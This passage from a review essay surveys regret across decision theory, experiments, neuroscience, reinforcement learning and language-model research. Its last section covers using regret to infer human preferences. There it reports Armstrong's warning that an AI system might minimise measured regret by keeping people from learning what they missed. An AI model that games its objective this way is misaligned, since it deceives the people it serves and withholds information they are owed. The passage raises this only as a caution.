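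*Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998) reports four further experiments. The cycles appeared again, mostly in the predicted direction, and event-splitting did not account for them. They were more common when participants saw the options in a table of acts and events. This fits the idea that people compare outcomes state by state, but it also means the effect depends on a layout that everyday choices rarely have.

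A later experiment was much less favourable to the theory. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, argued that giving everyone the same gambles may miss the range in which a particular person would cycle, so they measured the utility and regret functions of 54 students individually. To measure utility, they found the amount that made a student indifferent between two gambles. One paid €20 with probability one third and €16 otherwise, and the other paid the unknown amount with probability one third and €11 otherwise. They then replaced the €20 with that amount and repeated the question. Each increase makes up for the same €5 loss, so under regret theory the amounts are equally spaced in utility. On average they were about €20, €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90.

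The researchers used these amounts to build 14 sets of three gambles for each student. In one set, the utility differences between the gambles were −1, −1 and 2 steps in some order, as with A, B and C. All gambles had the same number of states, which ruled out event-splitting.

Of the 50 students in the final analysis, 35 had a convex regret function, as regret theory requires. Yet only 6% to 20% cycled on any given set, and averaged over the sets, about 4% cycled in the predicted direction and 6% in the opposite one. In simulations of people who followed the theory but made errors, the share of cycles was always above 25%, and around 50% under realistic assumptions. The students saw the options in a table, so the layout does not explain why they cycled so little. Prospect theory, which allows no comparisons between acts, predicted their choices better.

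Q may not be convex everywhere. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, measured Q for 56 students and found it mostly convex for 30 and mostly concave for 12. But for most students, doubling the smallest difference less than doubled its weight. If the smallest difference has a weight of 1, the median weight was 1.53 for a difference twice as large and 4.33 for one five times as large. If one unit in the example with A, B and C equals that smallest difference, two differences of 1 outweigh one difference of 2, and the cycle runs the other way. The smallest difference corresponded to about €190, which is not a trivial amount.

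*Risky decision making* (2016) also concludes that the earlier evidence for systematic cycles, including the 1991 experiment, was not decisive. A designer who wants to predict people's choices therefore has little reason to build cycles into a model. The subtraction can still describe regret after the event, because that description makes no claim about how people choose.

### Regret over violated values

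Payoffs assign a number to every outcome, but an agent may have only a list of things it values. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) defines regret for such an agent. Its example is Anna, a robot that cleans a shopping centre and should water the plants, empty the bins, clean the windows, collect litter and sweep the floor. A customer, Ben, can get in the way, for instance by blocking a bin.

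The regret from one course of events to another is the set of values whose status differs between them. If Anna neither waters the plants nor empties the bins, but could have watered the plants, she regrets that the plants are dry. She does not regret the full bins, because they would have been full in either case.

The set also includes any compensations. Suppose the parent who takes a sick child to the hospital while the other parent is away ranks the child's treatment above the party. When the hospital trip is compared with going to the party, the parent's set contains "party missed" and "child treated". To compare sets, Parker and colleagues go through the values in order of priority and, at each level, subtract the number violated from the number satisfied. The first level at which two sets differ decides which is better. Since the treatment comes first, the parent's set is better than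 the empty set, and on balance there is nothing to regret. A parent who left the child untreated would have a set worse than the empty one.

Anna's anticipated regret for a plan is the worst set that could result from it across all of Ben's possible actions, and she should choose a plan whose worst set is least bad. This is minimax regret without payoffs. Parker and colleagues prove that the plans this rule selects are exactly those that minimise anticipated responsibility. Following Lorini and Schwarzentruber, they hold an agent responsible for a fact if it could have prevented that fact. To be responsible for several values together, the agent must have been able to change them all at once. If Anna could have watered the plants or emptied the bins but not both, she is not responsible for both failures together.

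The model also allows excuses. Anna has an excuse for not following a better plan if her own plan would have been better had Ben acted differently. The player who lost with rock to a stranger has an excuse, because rock would have won if the stranger had played scissors. But the player whose brother always opens with paper has the same excuse, since the model contains no information about what others are likely to do.

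This approach lets an agent explain its choices in words. Anna can say that either plan might leave the plants dry when she could have watered them, but that one at least gets the bins emptied. The manager of the shopping centre would get little from a comparison of 0.8 with 0.4.

When all values have the same priority, however, the model's regret still depends only on how many more values another plan would have satisfied, and therefore on which plans are available. Suppose one plan completes all five tasks if Ben stays away and none if he doesn't, while a cautious plan completes two in either case. The largest regret is two tasks for the first plan and three for the cautious one, so Anna chooses the first. If a third plan completes all five tasks only when Ben is there, the largest regret rises to five for the first plan and stays at three for the cautious one, so Anna chooses the cautious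 plan.

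## Regret when the forgone outcome is unknown

A person can subtract her payoff from the one she missed only if she knows what she missed. The woman who takes $10 instead of betting on a coin has a regret of 90 or 0, depending on how the coin lands. If nobody tosses the coin because she declined the bet, neither number describes her situation. To cover such cases, an action-based model also needs an epistemic part that represents what the agent believes after everyone has acted.

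*Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) models regret when the forgone outcome is unknown. It uses psychological game theory, in which a player's utility can depend on beliefs as well as on what happens.

### Beliefs at the end of the game

When the game ends, each player has beliefs about what the others did, what they would have done in other circumstances, and how the chance events turned out. With these beliefs, a player can work out the expected payoff of every strategy that she could have followed. If M is the highest of these expected payoffs and m is the payoff she received, then

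regret = φ(M − m)

utility = m − θ × regret

The function φ turns the gap between the two payoffs into an intensity of feeling, which is zero when there is no gap and rises as the gap widens. Regret is linear if φ leaves the gap unchanged, as in most of the examples below. The number θ ≥ 0 measures the player's sensitivity to regret. If the player's choice turned out best, regret is zero, and the formula adds no bonus for rejoicing.

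Suppose the prize in the story of the three boxes is $90. While the two boxes the woman did not pick stay closed, she thinks each is equally likely to hold it. Either would have given her an expected $45, so the theory assigns her a regret of 45. When the host opens them and the prize is in the middle box, her regret rises to 90. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's logic assigns her regret in both situations. With a hundred boxes, the theory gives her a regret of about 0.91 before the host opens the rest and 90 afterwards. It therefore gives almost no regret to someone with a losing lottery ticket, while the logic assigns that person as much regret as anyone else.

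The theory also assigns regret to people who, in the logic, have none because they lack knowledge. Sanaz, who sent Pavel no gift, did not know whether the mail would have delivered one. If she thinks delivery was 90% likely and values his having the gift at 10, her regret is 9, ignoring the gift's price.

Similarly, a man who misses a train may not know that the railway cancelled it. If 95% of trains run and catching this one was worth 100 to him, his regret is 95. It falls to 0 if he hears about the cancellation and would have risen to 100 if he had heard that the train ran. On average the news leaves his regret unchanged, because leaving earlier is his best alternative whatever he hears. Opening the boxes always raises the woman's regret, because it shows her which alternative was best.

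*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (2025) defines a "harsh" regret, which finds the best payoff in each possible case and then averages, instead of averaging first. The woman's harsh regret is 90 even while the boxes are closed, which is closer to the logicians' result.

*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) compares the payoff received with each possible result of the forgone lottery and averages the comparisons. Its definition can be limited to the results that would have been better. With that limit, someone who took a certain $1 instead of a lottery that pays $2 with probability 0.6 has a regret of 0.6. Battigalli and colleagues' formula gives 0.2, because it also counts the chance of winning nothing against the lottery.

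According to *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021), nobody can regret an outcome they never learn. This is hard to reconcile with the lifelong regrets about inaction that Gilovich and Medvec studied, since people rarely find out what would have happened if they had acted.

### When playing safe hides the result

A player's choice can depend on what she will believe at the end of the game. Suppose she can choose between a guaranteed payoff of 1 and a risky option that pays 2 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. In one version of the game, she learns the result of the risky option whatever she chooses, while in the other she learns it only if she takes the risk.

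| | Taking the risk | Playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 1.2 | 1 |
| Expected regret if she always learns the result | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected regret if playing safe hides the result | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If she takes the risk and gets nothing, which happens 40% of the time, she regrets the 1 she could have had. If she plays safe and learns the result, she has a regret of 1 whenever the risk would have paid off, which is 60% of the time. If she plays safe and doesn't learn the result, she compares her 1 with the risky option's expected 1.2.

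If she always learns the result of the risk, her expected utility is 1.2 − 0.4θ for taking it and 1 − 0.6θ for playing safe, so the risk is better for every θ. If she doesn't learn the result when she plays safe, the expected utility of playing safe is 1 − 0.2θ, while that of the risk is unchanged. The two options are then equally good at θ = 1, and she plays safe if θ is higher.

This resembles ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before, but a risk-averse player who feels no regret would make the same choice in both versions because the payoffs and their probabilities are the same.

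With linear regret, a player's utility equals (1 + θ)m − θM. If she learns the same things about the other players and chance whatever she does, the expected value of M is the same for all her options. In the version where she always learns the result, it is 1.6. Her choice affects only the first term, so she picks the option with the highest expected payoff, whatever the value of θ. Battigalli and colleagues prove this for every finite game in which a player's feedback about the others does not depend on her own strategy. An example is a sealed-bid auction in which the auctioneer publishes all the bids afterwards.

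The result also requires regret to be linear. Suppose the woman with the $10 always sees how the coin lands, but it lands heads only 8% of the time. The bet is worth $8 on average, so with linear regret she takes the $10 however sensitive she is to regret. If regret instead grows with the square of the gap and θ is 0.01, her expected utility is about 3.5 for the $10 and 7.1 for the bet. She bets, because squaring makes her regret over missing the $100 far larger than her regret over missing the $10.

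If a game has no chance moves and the player is certain of the others' strategies whenever she has to act, regret does not affect her choice, even if regret is not linear. She expects no regret from the option with the highest payoff and some regret from any other.

Several economic situations resemble the version in which playing safe hides the result. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. If the auctioneer reveals only the winning bid, losers learn what the winner paid, but the winner cannot see how much less she could have paid. Bidding high therefore protects a bidder from regret. A bidder with linear regret bids at least as much as she would if the auctioneer published every bid, given the same beliefs about her competitor.

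Battigalli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a voter who is unsure whether climate scientists are right. If she supports a carbon tax, she may never find out whether it was necessary, but if she opposes it, she will see what happens to the climate. Voters who are more sensitive to regret should therefore be more willing to support the tax, unless they expect to die before the consequences appear and so would learn nothing either way.

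### A share price and a casino bet

A player who sees a chance event may not learn what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Someone who decides against buying a share can find out what she missed by looking up its price a month later, because the price would have been the same if she had bought it. Someone who flips a coin in her kitchen instead of going to a casino learns nothing about the bet she didn't place.

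With the same payoffs and probabilities as before, the person who can look up the share price always learns the result of the risky option, so she buys the share however sensitive she is to regret. The person in the kitchen has a regret of 0.2 whichever way her coin lands, and she stays at home if θ is above 1. Most theories of choice treat the two problems as identical.

To represent the difference, a model has to specify whether a chance event would have turned out the same way if the player had acted differently. For the share, Battigalli and colleagues use a single chance move with two possible results, which applies to both of her options. For the casino, they use a separate chance move for each option, which gives four combinations of results. She sees only the result of the option she chose.

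The same distinction matters in STIT, where an extra agent can represent chance and the formula for regret holds that agent's choice fixed. Holding the choice fixed is correct for the share. For the casino, the designer has to give the extra agent an option for each of the four combinations, because otherwise the kitchen coin's result would settle the bet in the model.

A player may also prefer one risk to another because choosing it reveals less. Suppose she can save her money and have 1, buy a share that pays 2 or 0 with equal chances, or place a casino bet with the same payoffs and odds. She always sees the share price but learns the result of the bet only if she places it. If she buys the share and it fails, she compares her 0 with the 1 she would have had from saving or, on average, from the bet. If she places the bet and loses, she also knows how the share did, so half the time she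 compares her 0 with the 2 it would have paid, and otherwise with the 1 from saving. Her expected regret is 0.5 for the share and 0.75 for the bet, so she prefers the share, although both pay the same on average.

Battigalli and colleagues also give an example of a player who refuses free and useful information, but the example does not follow from their own definition. The player can bet 1 at even odds. Her chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.3, and a signal would tell her which. With the signal, she bets only if her chance is 0.6. Overall, this gives her an expected gain of 0.1 and an expected regret of 0.2.

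The conclusion that a player with θ between 0.5 and 1 does better to ignore the signal and not bet depends on valuing that choice at 0. But a player who ignores the signal passes up a strategy with an expected payoff of 0.1, which the definition counts as regret. When this regret is included, she is better off with the signal for every θ in that range.

### How others would have responded

A different choice by one player may lead the others to act differently. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money, say $100. If the other player accepts, they divide the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers $50 and the other player accepts.

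If "accept" and "refuse" are the responder's only choices in a STIT model of the ultimatum game, the formula for "could have prevented" holds "accept" fixed. It therefore implies that the proposer could have offered $1 and kept $99, and it cannot represent that the responder would probably have refused. A designer can avoid this by making the responder's choice a plan, such as "accept $20 or more". But the proposer saw only one acceptance and does not know the plan, so the proposer has no regret in the logic.

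In Battigalli and colleagues' theory, regret depends on the proposer's beliefs about which offers the responder would have accepted. Suppose the proposer offered $50 of $100, the responder accepted, and the best alternative was to offer $30, which the proposer thinks the responder would have accepted with probability 0.8. That alternative had an expected payoff of $56, compared with the $50 the proposer kept, so the proposer's regret is 6. The regret rises to 30 if the proposer learns that the responder would have accepted $20, and falls to 0 if the proposer learns that the responder would have accepted nothing below $50.

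In another of Battigalli and colleagues' examples, Bob has a job offer that is about to expire and may get a better one elsewhere. He asks the agency that made the offer for more time. If it refuses, he has to accept or decline before he knows whether the better offer will come. The agency would most like him to accept now, but would rather give him more time than have him decline. Suppose Bob is very sensitive to regret. If he would later find out about the better offer, he would decline, so the agency gives him more time. If he would never find out, he would accept, so the agency refuses. Its decision depends on what Bob would learn after the game, which standard game theory treats as irrelevant.

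Other players can also affect what a person learns. In a game that Cerrone, Feri and Neary devised, two players each choose between a certain payoff and the same gamble, and both see the gamble's result if either takes it. Suppose the certain payoff is 1, the gamble pays 2.2 or nothing with equal chances, and both players have a θ of 1.

| | Expected utility of the gamble | Expected utility of playing safe |
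|---|---|---|
| The other player gambles | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The other player plays safe | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Neither player's choice affects the other's payoff, but a player who chooses the safe option can avoid seeing the risky option's result only if the other player also plays safe. Each player therefore prefers to make the same choice as the other.

### Experiments on feedback

Anticipated regret leads people to avoid situations where they would feel regret, so asking them afterwards how they feel can miss its effect. David Bell suggested in 1983 detecting regret by testing whether people care if they will learn the result of a gamble they turn down.

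Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996), in *Consequences of regret aversion*, ran this test with a safer and a riskier gamble that were about equally attractive. Participants always expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some also expected to learn the riskier gamble's result whatever they chose, and others expected to learn the safer gamble's result. People tended to choose the gamble whose result they would learn anyway, which kept the other result hidden. Expected feedback could therefore make them more cautious or more willing to take risks. Ordinary risk aversion predicts no difference, since the gambles stayed the same.

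In *Consequences of Regret Aversion 2*, Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997) found similar effects in investment decisions and the ultimatum game. Proposers who expected to learn the lowest offer the other player would have accepted made lower offers. These offers were more likely to be refused, but the proposer was less likely to discover that a lower offer would have succeeded.

Feedback may also affect choices for reasons other than regret. *Feedback-induced dispositional changes in risk preferences* reports seven experiments with 538 people, in which feedback consistently increased risk-taking. A common explanation, that repeated feedback changes how people perceive the probabilities, cannot account for the effect of feedback that people only expect, because they have seen no results when they choose.

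### Regret and the orbitofrontal cortex

*The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes. Participants repeatedly chose between two wheels of fortune, each with two possible results from −200 to 200 French francs. In some rounds, only the chosen wheel's arrow spun. In others, both arrows spun, so participants could see what the other wheel would have paid. After each round, they rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to 50 (extremely happy).

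When healthy people lost 50 and saw that the other wheel would have won 200, they felt very bad. The same loss left them feeling neutral if the other wheel would have lost 200. Even a gain of 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel would have paid 200. The patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the other wheel's result did not affect their ratings. Three other patients, with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, responded much like the healthy participants.

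The researchers also estimated how strongly various factors influenced the participants' choices in the rounds where they saw both results.

| | Healthy participants | Orbitofrontal patients |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on expected payoff | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Weight on anticipated regret | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Average earnings in the whole experiment (francs) | 367 | −110 |

The two groups weighted expected payoffs similarly, but the patients' weight on anticipated regret was not significantly different from zero. The groups' weights on regret differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with only five patients. Anticipated disappointment had no significant effect in either group.

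Camille and colleagues assumed that participants who saw only their own wheel felt no regret, so they left those rounds out of their analysis of choices. In Battigalli and colleagues' theory, a participant who lost 50 would still feel some regret if the other wheel had a higher expected payoff. One could test this by checking whether people who see only their own wheel feel worse after a loss when the other wheel had a higher expected payoff.

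Later work supports a role for the frontal lobes but is less clear about which part matters. The review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* reports that people with orbitofrontal injuries react less strongly to situations that induce regret and do not adjust their gambling to avoid it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* found no study of counterfactual thinking in patients whose damage was limited to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal region. It also describes patients with prefrontal damage who rarely thought of alternatives spontaneously but did as well as healthy people when answering specific questions about them. Such patients may still be able to work out what another choice would have brought if prompted.

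Other methods also point to the orbitofrontal cortex. *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the left side changed how much regret people felt, although the researchers did not test the right side. An imaging study described in *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* measured regret as the payoff of the better alternative minus the payoff received. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and two other regions rose with this difference.

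*The Road Not Taken* describes recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that had to choose the correct side of a maze to get food. After a rat went to the wrong side, its brain activity briefly represented the other side, where the food would have been. The rats already knew both locations, so the recordings show how the brain may represent a known alternative, but not how it represents one whose outcome the animal has never learned.

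## Regret in learning agents and language models

A person who regrets a choice compares it with another one using beliefs she already holds, whereas a learning agent has to build up such beliefs from experience. Machine learning researchers use the word "regret" in several senses. Analysts use it for a measure of how far an agent fell short of the best fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions. Some game-playing algorithms store a regret value for each action and learn from it. Other researchers model regret as an emotion.

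### Regret as a score and as a stored number

Suppose a program plays three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which a win pays 1 and a loss or draw pays 0.

| Round | Opponent plays | Program plays | Program gets | Rock would pay | Paper would pay | Scissors would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paper | rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | rock | scissors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
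| Total | | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The analyst's score, usually called cumulative regret, is

R = max [*u*₁(*a*) + … + *uₙ*(*a*)] − [*u*₁(*a*₁) + … + *uₙ*(*aₙ*)]

Here *uₜ*(*a*) is what action *a* would have earned in round *t* given the opponent's actual move, *aₜ* is the action the program took, and the maximum is over all actions *a*. The best fixed policy is to play scissors every time, which would have earned 2, so the cumulative regret is 2. Adding up the regret of each separate round, as decision theorists define it, gives 3, because each round had a winning move, though no single move would have won all three. Cumulative regret can also be negative. A program that played scissors, scissors and paper would have won every round, and its cumulative regret would be −1.

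A game-playing algorithm can store a similar total for each action:

R(*a*) = [*u*₁(*a*) − *u*₁(*a*₁)] + … + [*uₙ*(*a*) − *uₙ*(*aₙ*)]

After the three rounds, the totals are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under regret matching, the program chooses its next move with probabilities proportional to the positive totals, so it plays scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third. The largest total always equals the cumulative regret, which is the analyst's score, so a program that keeps every total small also keeps that score low.

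Counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm developed for games such as poker, extends this idea to games with many moves and hidden cards. It keeps separate regret totals for every situation a player can recognise, and weights each regret by how likely that situation is to arise from chance and the other players' moves.

The different notions of regret contain different parts of an appraisal.

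| | Evaluation | Counterfactual | Knowledge held by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cumulative regret** | payoffs | one fixed policy for all rounds | none needed |
| **Stored regret** | payoffs | each other action, with the opponent's moves held fixed | a running total for each action |
| **Regret as an emotion** | the agent's own estimates of value | a better action at a particular moment | updated beliefs about the chosen action and the alternatives |

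An analyst can judge an agent by regret even if the agent does not know what it missed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game in which three players trade coloured chips. One player valued blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10, and gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red, a trade that would have gained the first player $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. The researchers call this forced regret. Agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, captured about as much of the possible gains as human players but had high rates of forced regret because they committed their chips early. The label depends on later offers, so it does not show that an agent noticed its loss or could have foreseen it.

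### Regret computed from action values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. Many such agents store an action value, written Q(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the agent compares this estimate with the reward it received plus the estimated value of what comes next. It then adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference, called the temporal-difference error.

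Broekens and Dai (2019), in *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*, build the emotion from these updates. Once the agent has revised its values, its regret about an action it took is

Regret(*aₜ*) = max Q(*sₜ*, *b*) − Q(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

where the maximum covers every action *b* available at that point. Regret is zero if the chosen action still looks best, however badly it turned out.

They tested this in a maze where one arm led to a candy worth 20 and the other to a target worth 30. After the agent had learned to go to the target, they lowered the target's reward and let the agent walk there again. With a new reward of 29, the agent got less than it expected but had no regret, because the target was still the better choice. In the economists' theories, this would count as disappointment.

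When the reward fell to 10 or −30, the agent did have regret, but which action it regretted depended on how it revised its values. The Q-learning method assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. The untried actions along the path kept their old, high values, so the lower reward didn't reduce the values of earlier steps, and the agent regretted only its last step. The Sarsa method uses the actions the agent really took, so the loss spread along the whole path, including steps before the fork, even though the agent could still have turned towards the candy after taking them. Most of the regret fell on the wrong turn at the fork only when the agent simulated many runs for every available action along its path.

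The formula therefore needs good estimates for actions the agent did not take, and in this experiment those came only from a simulator. Broekens and Dai judged for themselves which pattern was plausible, without asking people what they would regret in the same maze. The agent also regretted a turn at the fork that was reasonable given what it had learned, since the reward changed only afterward.

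### When regret helps learning

Dix and Kefalidou's *Regret from cognition to code* (2021) adds regret to a simple learning program that plays a small version of the card game Pontoon. Each player holds one card worth 1 to 3, may take a second, and loses if the total exceeds 4. The game deals the second card even if the player declines it, so the program can always work out how the other choice would have turned out.

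The basic learner strengthens a response by 10 after a win and weakens it by 10 after a loss. The regret module also subtracts regret, which is the difference between the best possible result and the actual one. If the program loses when the other choice would have won, its regret is 20, and with full weight on regret the loss counts as −30. A loss that no choice could have avoided still counts as −10.

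Dix and Kefalidou ran each setting 10,000 times. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible strategy and 100% the best, one typical learner reached 90.8% without regret and 95.3% with it after 10,000 games. Learners without regret needed 2.5 to 10 times as many games to reach the same level as those with it, though the range given in the paper's abstract is 3 to 10 times. Part of this advantage probably comes from extra information, because the regret module uses the result of the option not taken, which the basic learner ignores. A fairer comparison would be with a learner that updates both options after every game.

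People usually have to guess what the option they didn't choose would have given them. Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’*, studied this with 176 people who picked fruit from three trees over 60 rounds. The trees gave ripe fruit with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and participants saw only the fruit from the tree they chose. One group rated how much they regretted their choice after every rotten fruit in the first 30 rounds, and another did so in the last 30. A control group gave no regret ratings.

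Each person's score was the sum of the probabilities of the trees they chose, so someone who always picked the best tree would score 42. People who rated their regret early scored 1.62 points lower than the control group, with a 95% credible interval from 0.32 to 2.90. The researchers had expected late regret to help, but people who rated it late scored 0.69 lower than the control group, which is compatible with no difference. Participants reported more regret after choosing worse trees, with ratings about 14 points out of 100 higher for the worst tree than for the best.

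To explain the harm, Petrova and colleagues compared models in which a learner starts by giving every tree a 50% chance of ripe fruit and updates this estimate by counting. In the model without regret, a rotten fruit changes only the estimate for the chosen tree. In the "grass is greener" model, the learner also adds a fraction of an imaginary ripe fruit to its count for each of the other trees. If the fraction is one half, a single rotten fruit from the first tree raises the estimates for the other two from 50% to 60%, although the learner has seen no fruit from either.

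A third model is more realistic. After the learner picks a rotten fruit, the model uses the learner's current beliefs to sample an imaginary fruit for each unchosen tree, which may be ripe or rotten. In simulations, this slowed early learning but sometimes helped slightly late in the task. The imaginary fruit adds no new information, so any benefit probably comes from making a learner who already has good estimates act on them more consistently.

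In the groups that rated their regret, both models with imaginary fruit fitted people's choices better than the model without it, but the experiment could not tell the two apart. People who gave imaginary fruit more weight reported somewhat more regret (a correlation of 0.24) and chose worse trees (−0.39). The prompts may also have encouraged people to dwell on other trees more than they normally would. Still, the contrast with Pontoon makes sense, because the card game shows the program exactly what it missed, while early in the fruit game a person can do little more than guess what she missed.

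### Agents with regret or appraisal signals

An agent can also measure its regret using a teacher's scores. In *StepScorer*, Xu (2026) trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft while an already trained network, the teacher, scored every action. The regret of an action is the teacher's value for the best action minus its value for the one taken, and the program subtracts this regret from its reward at each step. The program solved the task in about 350 attempts, compared with over 550 without the regret penalty.

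Simple physics-based hints, without regret, had already cut the number to 400, and the count leaves out the teacher's own training. Xu's pseudocode also adds the regret where the text subtracts it, which would reward mistakes. Even in the text's version, only the teacher has the counterfactual knowledge, and the learning program receives a penalty with no information about what it should have done.

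*WhatIf* (2026) describes a robot that computes its own regret. After a failed attempt, it estimates the physical conditions, such as an object's mass and friction, and any passing disturbance, then simulates other actions under those conditions. Regret is the average advantage of the best alternative over the action it took, and it is zero if no action would have done better in that situation. As in Battigalli and colleagues' theory, the best alternative is the single action that does best on average over everything the robot considers possible, so regret does not include gains that would require choosing a different action for each possibility.

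On its next attempt, the robot keeps its estimates of mass and friction but assumes the disturbance will be different. Dix and Kefalidou remark that their model of regret cannot handle thoughts such as "if only, but it will never happen again". The robot's procedure handles this case by separating the conditions that will recur from those that won't.

Other agents use emotional signals that don't compare actions. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, want people who teach robots to see that a robot is learning even when it fails. Their signal is the average size of the last five temporal-difference errors, whether each surprise was good or bad, so finding unexpected dirt to clean and unexpectedly breaking a vase can both count as insight. A teacher can see from the signal that the robot has changed its estimates, but not whether another action would have been better.

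Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives an agent six appraisals, including how close it is to its goal, how certain it is and how well it can cope with nearby threats. To imitate anxiety, Prasad penalised the agent whenever its coping score was low. The agent went from choosing a valuable goal beside lava in 73% of runs to never choosing it, though it still completed the task by taking a safer, less valuable goal. Penalties of the same size that did not track the agent's situation had little or no effect on this choice. An appraisal can therefore change behaviour in a specific way without comparing what happened with what could have happened, but none of the six could distinguish a loss the agent caused from one it couldn't have prevented.

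### What language models infer about regret

A language model has no built-in definition of regret, so researchers test whether it has learned one from text. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, wrote 432 short stories, set in a game show, a business deal or a relationship, in which two people each cooperate or defect. The stories varied the outcome, whether the character considered it fair, and whom the character held accountable. Four models then chose the character's main emotion from anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief.

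The language models' accuracy ranged from 52.0% for Llama 3.1 to 57.9% for Gemma 7B, compared with about 17% for guessing. Ratings of how strongly the character felt each emotion depended mainly on the outcome and its fairness. Accountability made little difference, although it separates regret from disappointment in the formal models and in the experiments with human participants.

In a second test, the models read which emotion the character felt and had to infer what had happened. They tended to match anger, disappointment and regret to the case where the character cooperated and the other person defected. They rarely chose the case where both defected, even for disappointment, though a person can reasonably be disappointed that their partner didn't cooperate.

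The right answer for regret is less obvious. In the game show, each player secretly chooses to split the prize or steal it. A player who splits while the other steals gets nothing, and would also have got nothing by stealing. If he cares only about money, he has no regret under a payoff definition. He has reason to regret his choice only if he also minds having been cheated. A model that answers "regret" may be making a sensible guess about what the player wants.

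The correct answers in this test come from appraisal theory, not from people who read the stories, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. The models were small or are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about models in use in late 2026. *CAREBench* (2026) instead uses people's own accounts of events. It pairs each account with written explanations and ratings of 22 statements about relevance, certainty, goals, control and accountability, and allows several emotions at once. Researchers can therefore check whether a model misjudged the emotion or the appraisal behind it.

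Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, use "regret" to mean a model's admission of an earlier error, a definition that involves no payoff or forgone choice. They gave models false evidence to make them answer a question wrongly, then a hint, and finally the true evidence. They trained a classifier to detect these admissions from the model's internal activity, and disabling certain groups of artificial neurons together reduced the classifier's performance by up to 50.7%. Most of the admissions came after the model had seen the true evidence, so the classifier may partly be detecting that evidence.

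### Reading regret as evidence of what people want

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and usually assume that people prefer the one with the higher reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people also consider what might have happened. They may prefer a decision that would have worked out well in most circumstances to a risky one that happened to earn more. This involves comparing the results of the same decision under different circumstances, which is closer to what economists call disappointment than to what they call regret.

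*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) defines the regret of a step as the reward a person gives up by taking it. In a setting without chance, this is the best total reward available before the step, minus the sum of the step's reward and the best total available after it. Suppose a courier can collect 1 point and reach a dead end, or collect nothing and reach a road worth 10. The first step has a regret of 9 and the second has none, although the first earns more immediately. The researchers taught participants to judge routes this way. People who need this training may not judge by regret on their own, so a developer who assumes they do can misinterpret their preferences.

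Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using regret to infer what people want, because behaviour alone does not determine it. A woman who takes a sword when offered a sword or an iPhone may want the sword and choose sensibly, or want the phone and always choose the opposite of what she wants. More observations do not help, because both accounts predict the same actions. Choosing between them requires an assumption that observation cannot supply, and Armstrong suggests assuming that people reveal what they truly value when they feel or express regret.

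In Armstrong's example, a person receives one of the two gifts by chance, and is happy if it is the sword and unhappy if it is the phone. Under the assumption, she values the sword more. Logicians would call her unhappiness sadness or disappointment, because she made no choice. Armstrong uses "regret" more broadly, as Richardson does. It is still possible under the assumption that she tried to lie about her taste and failed. If she also tries to get the sword when she can, the simplest explanation is that she wants it and acts sensibly.

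People also express feelings they don't have, for instance to a relative who has just given them a present. If the assumption needs a long list of exceptions, the appeal to simplicity is much weaker. Armstrong suggests asking people which of their regrets were genuine and treating their answers as correct, which adds another assumption of the same kind. He also warns against relying on regret alone, since an AI system might then minimise it, for example by keeping people from finding out what they missed.

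Even sincere regret depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose someone picks the tree most likely to give ripe fruit, gets a rotten one, and wishes she had chosen another tree. She still wants ripe fruit, so an assistant that treated her regret as a preference for the other tree would steer her to a worse choice. To learn what she wants, it also has to work out what she believes the other tree would have given her.
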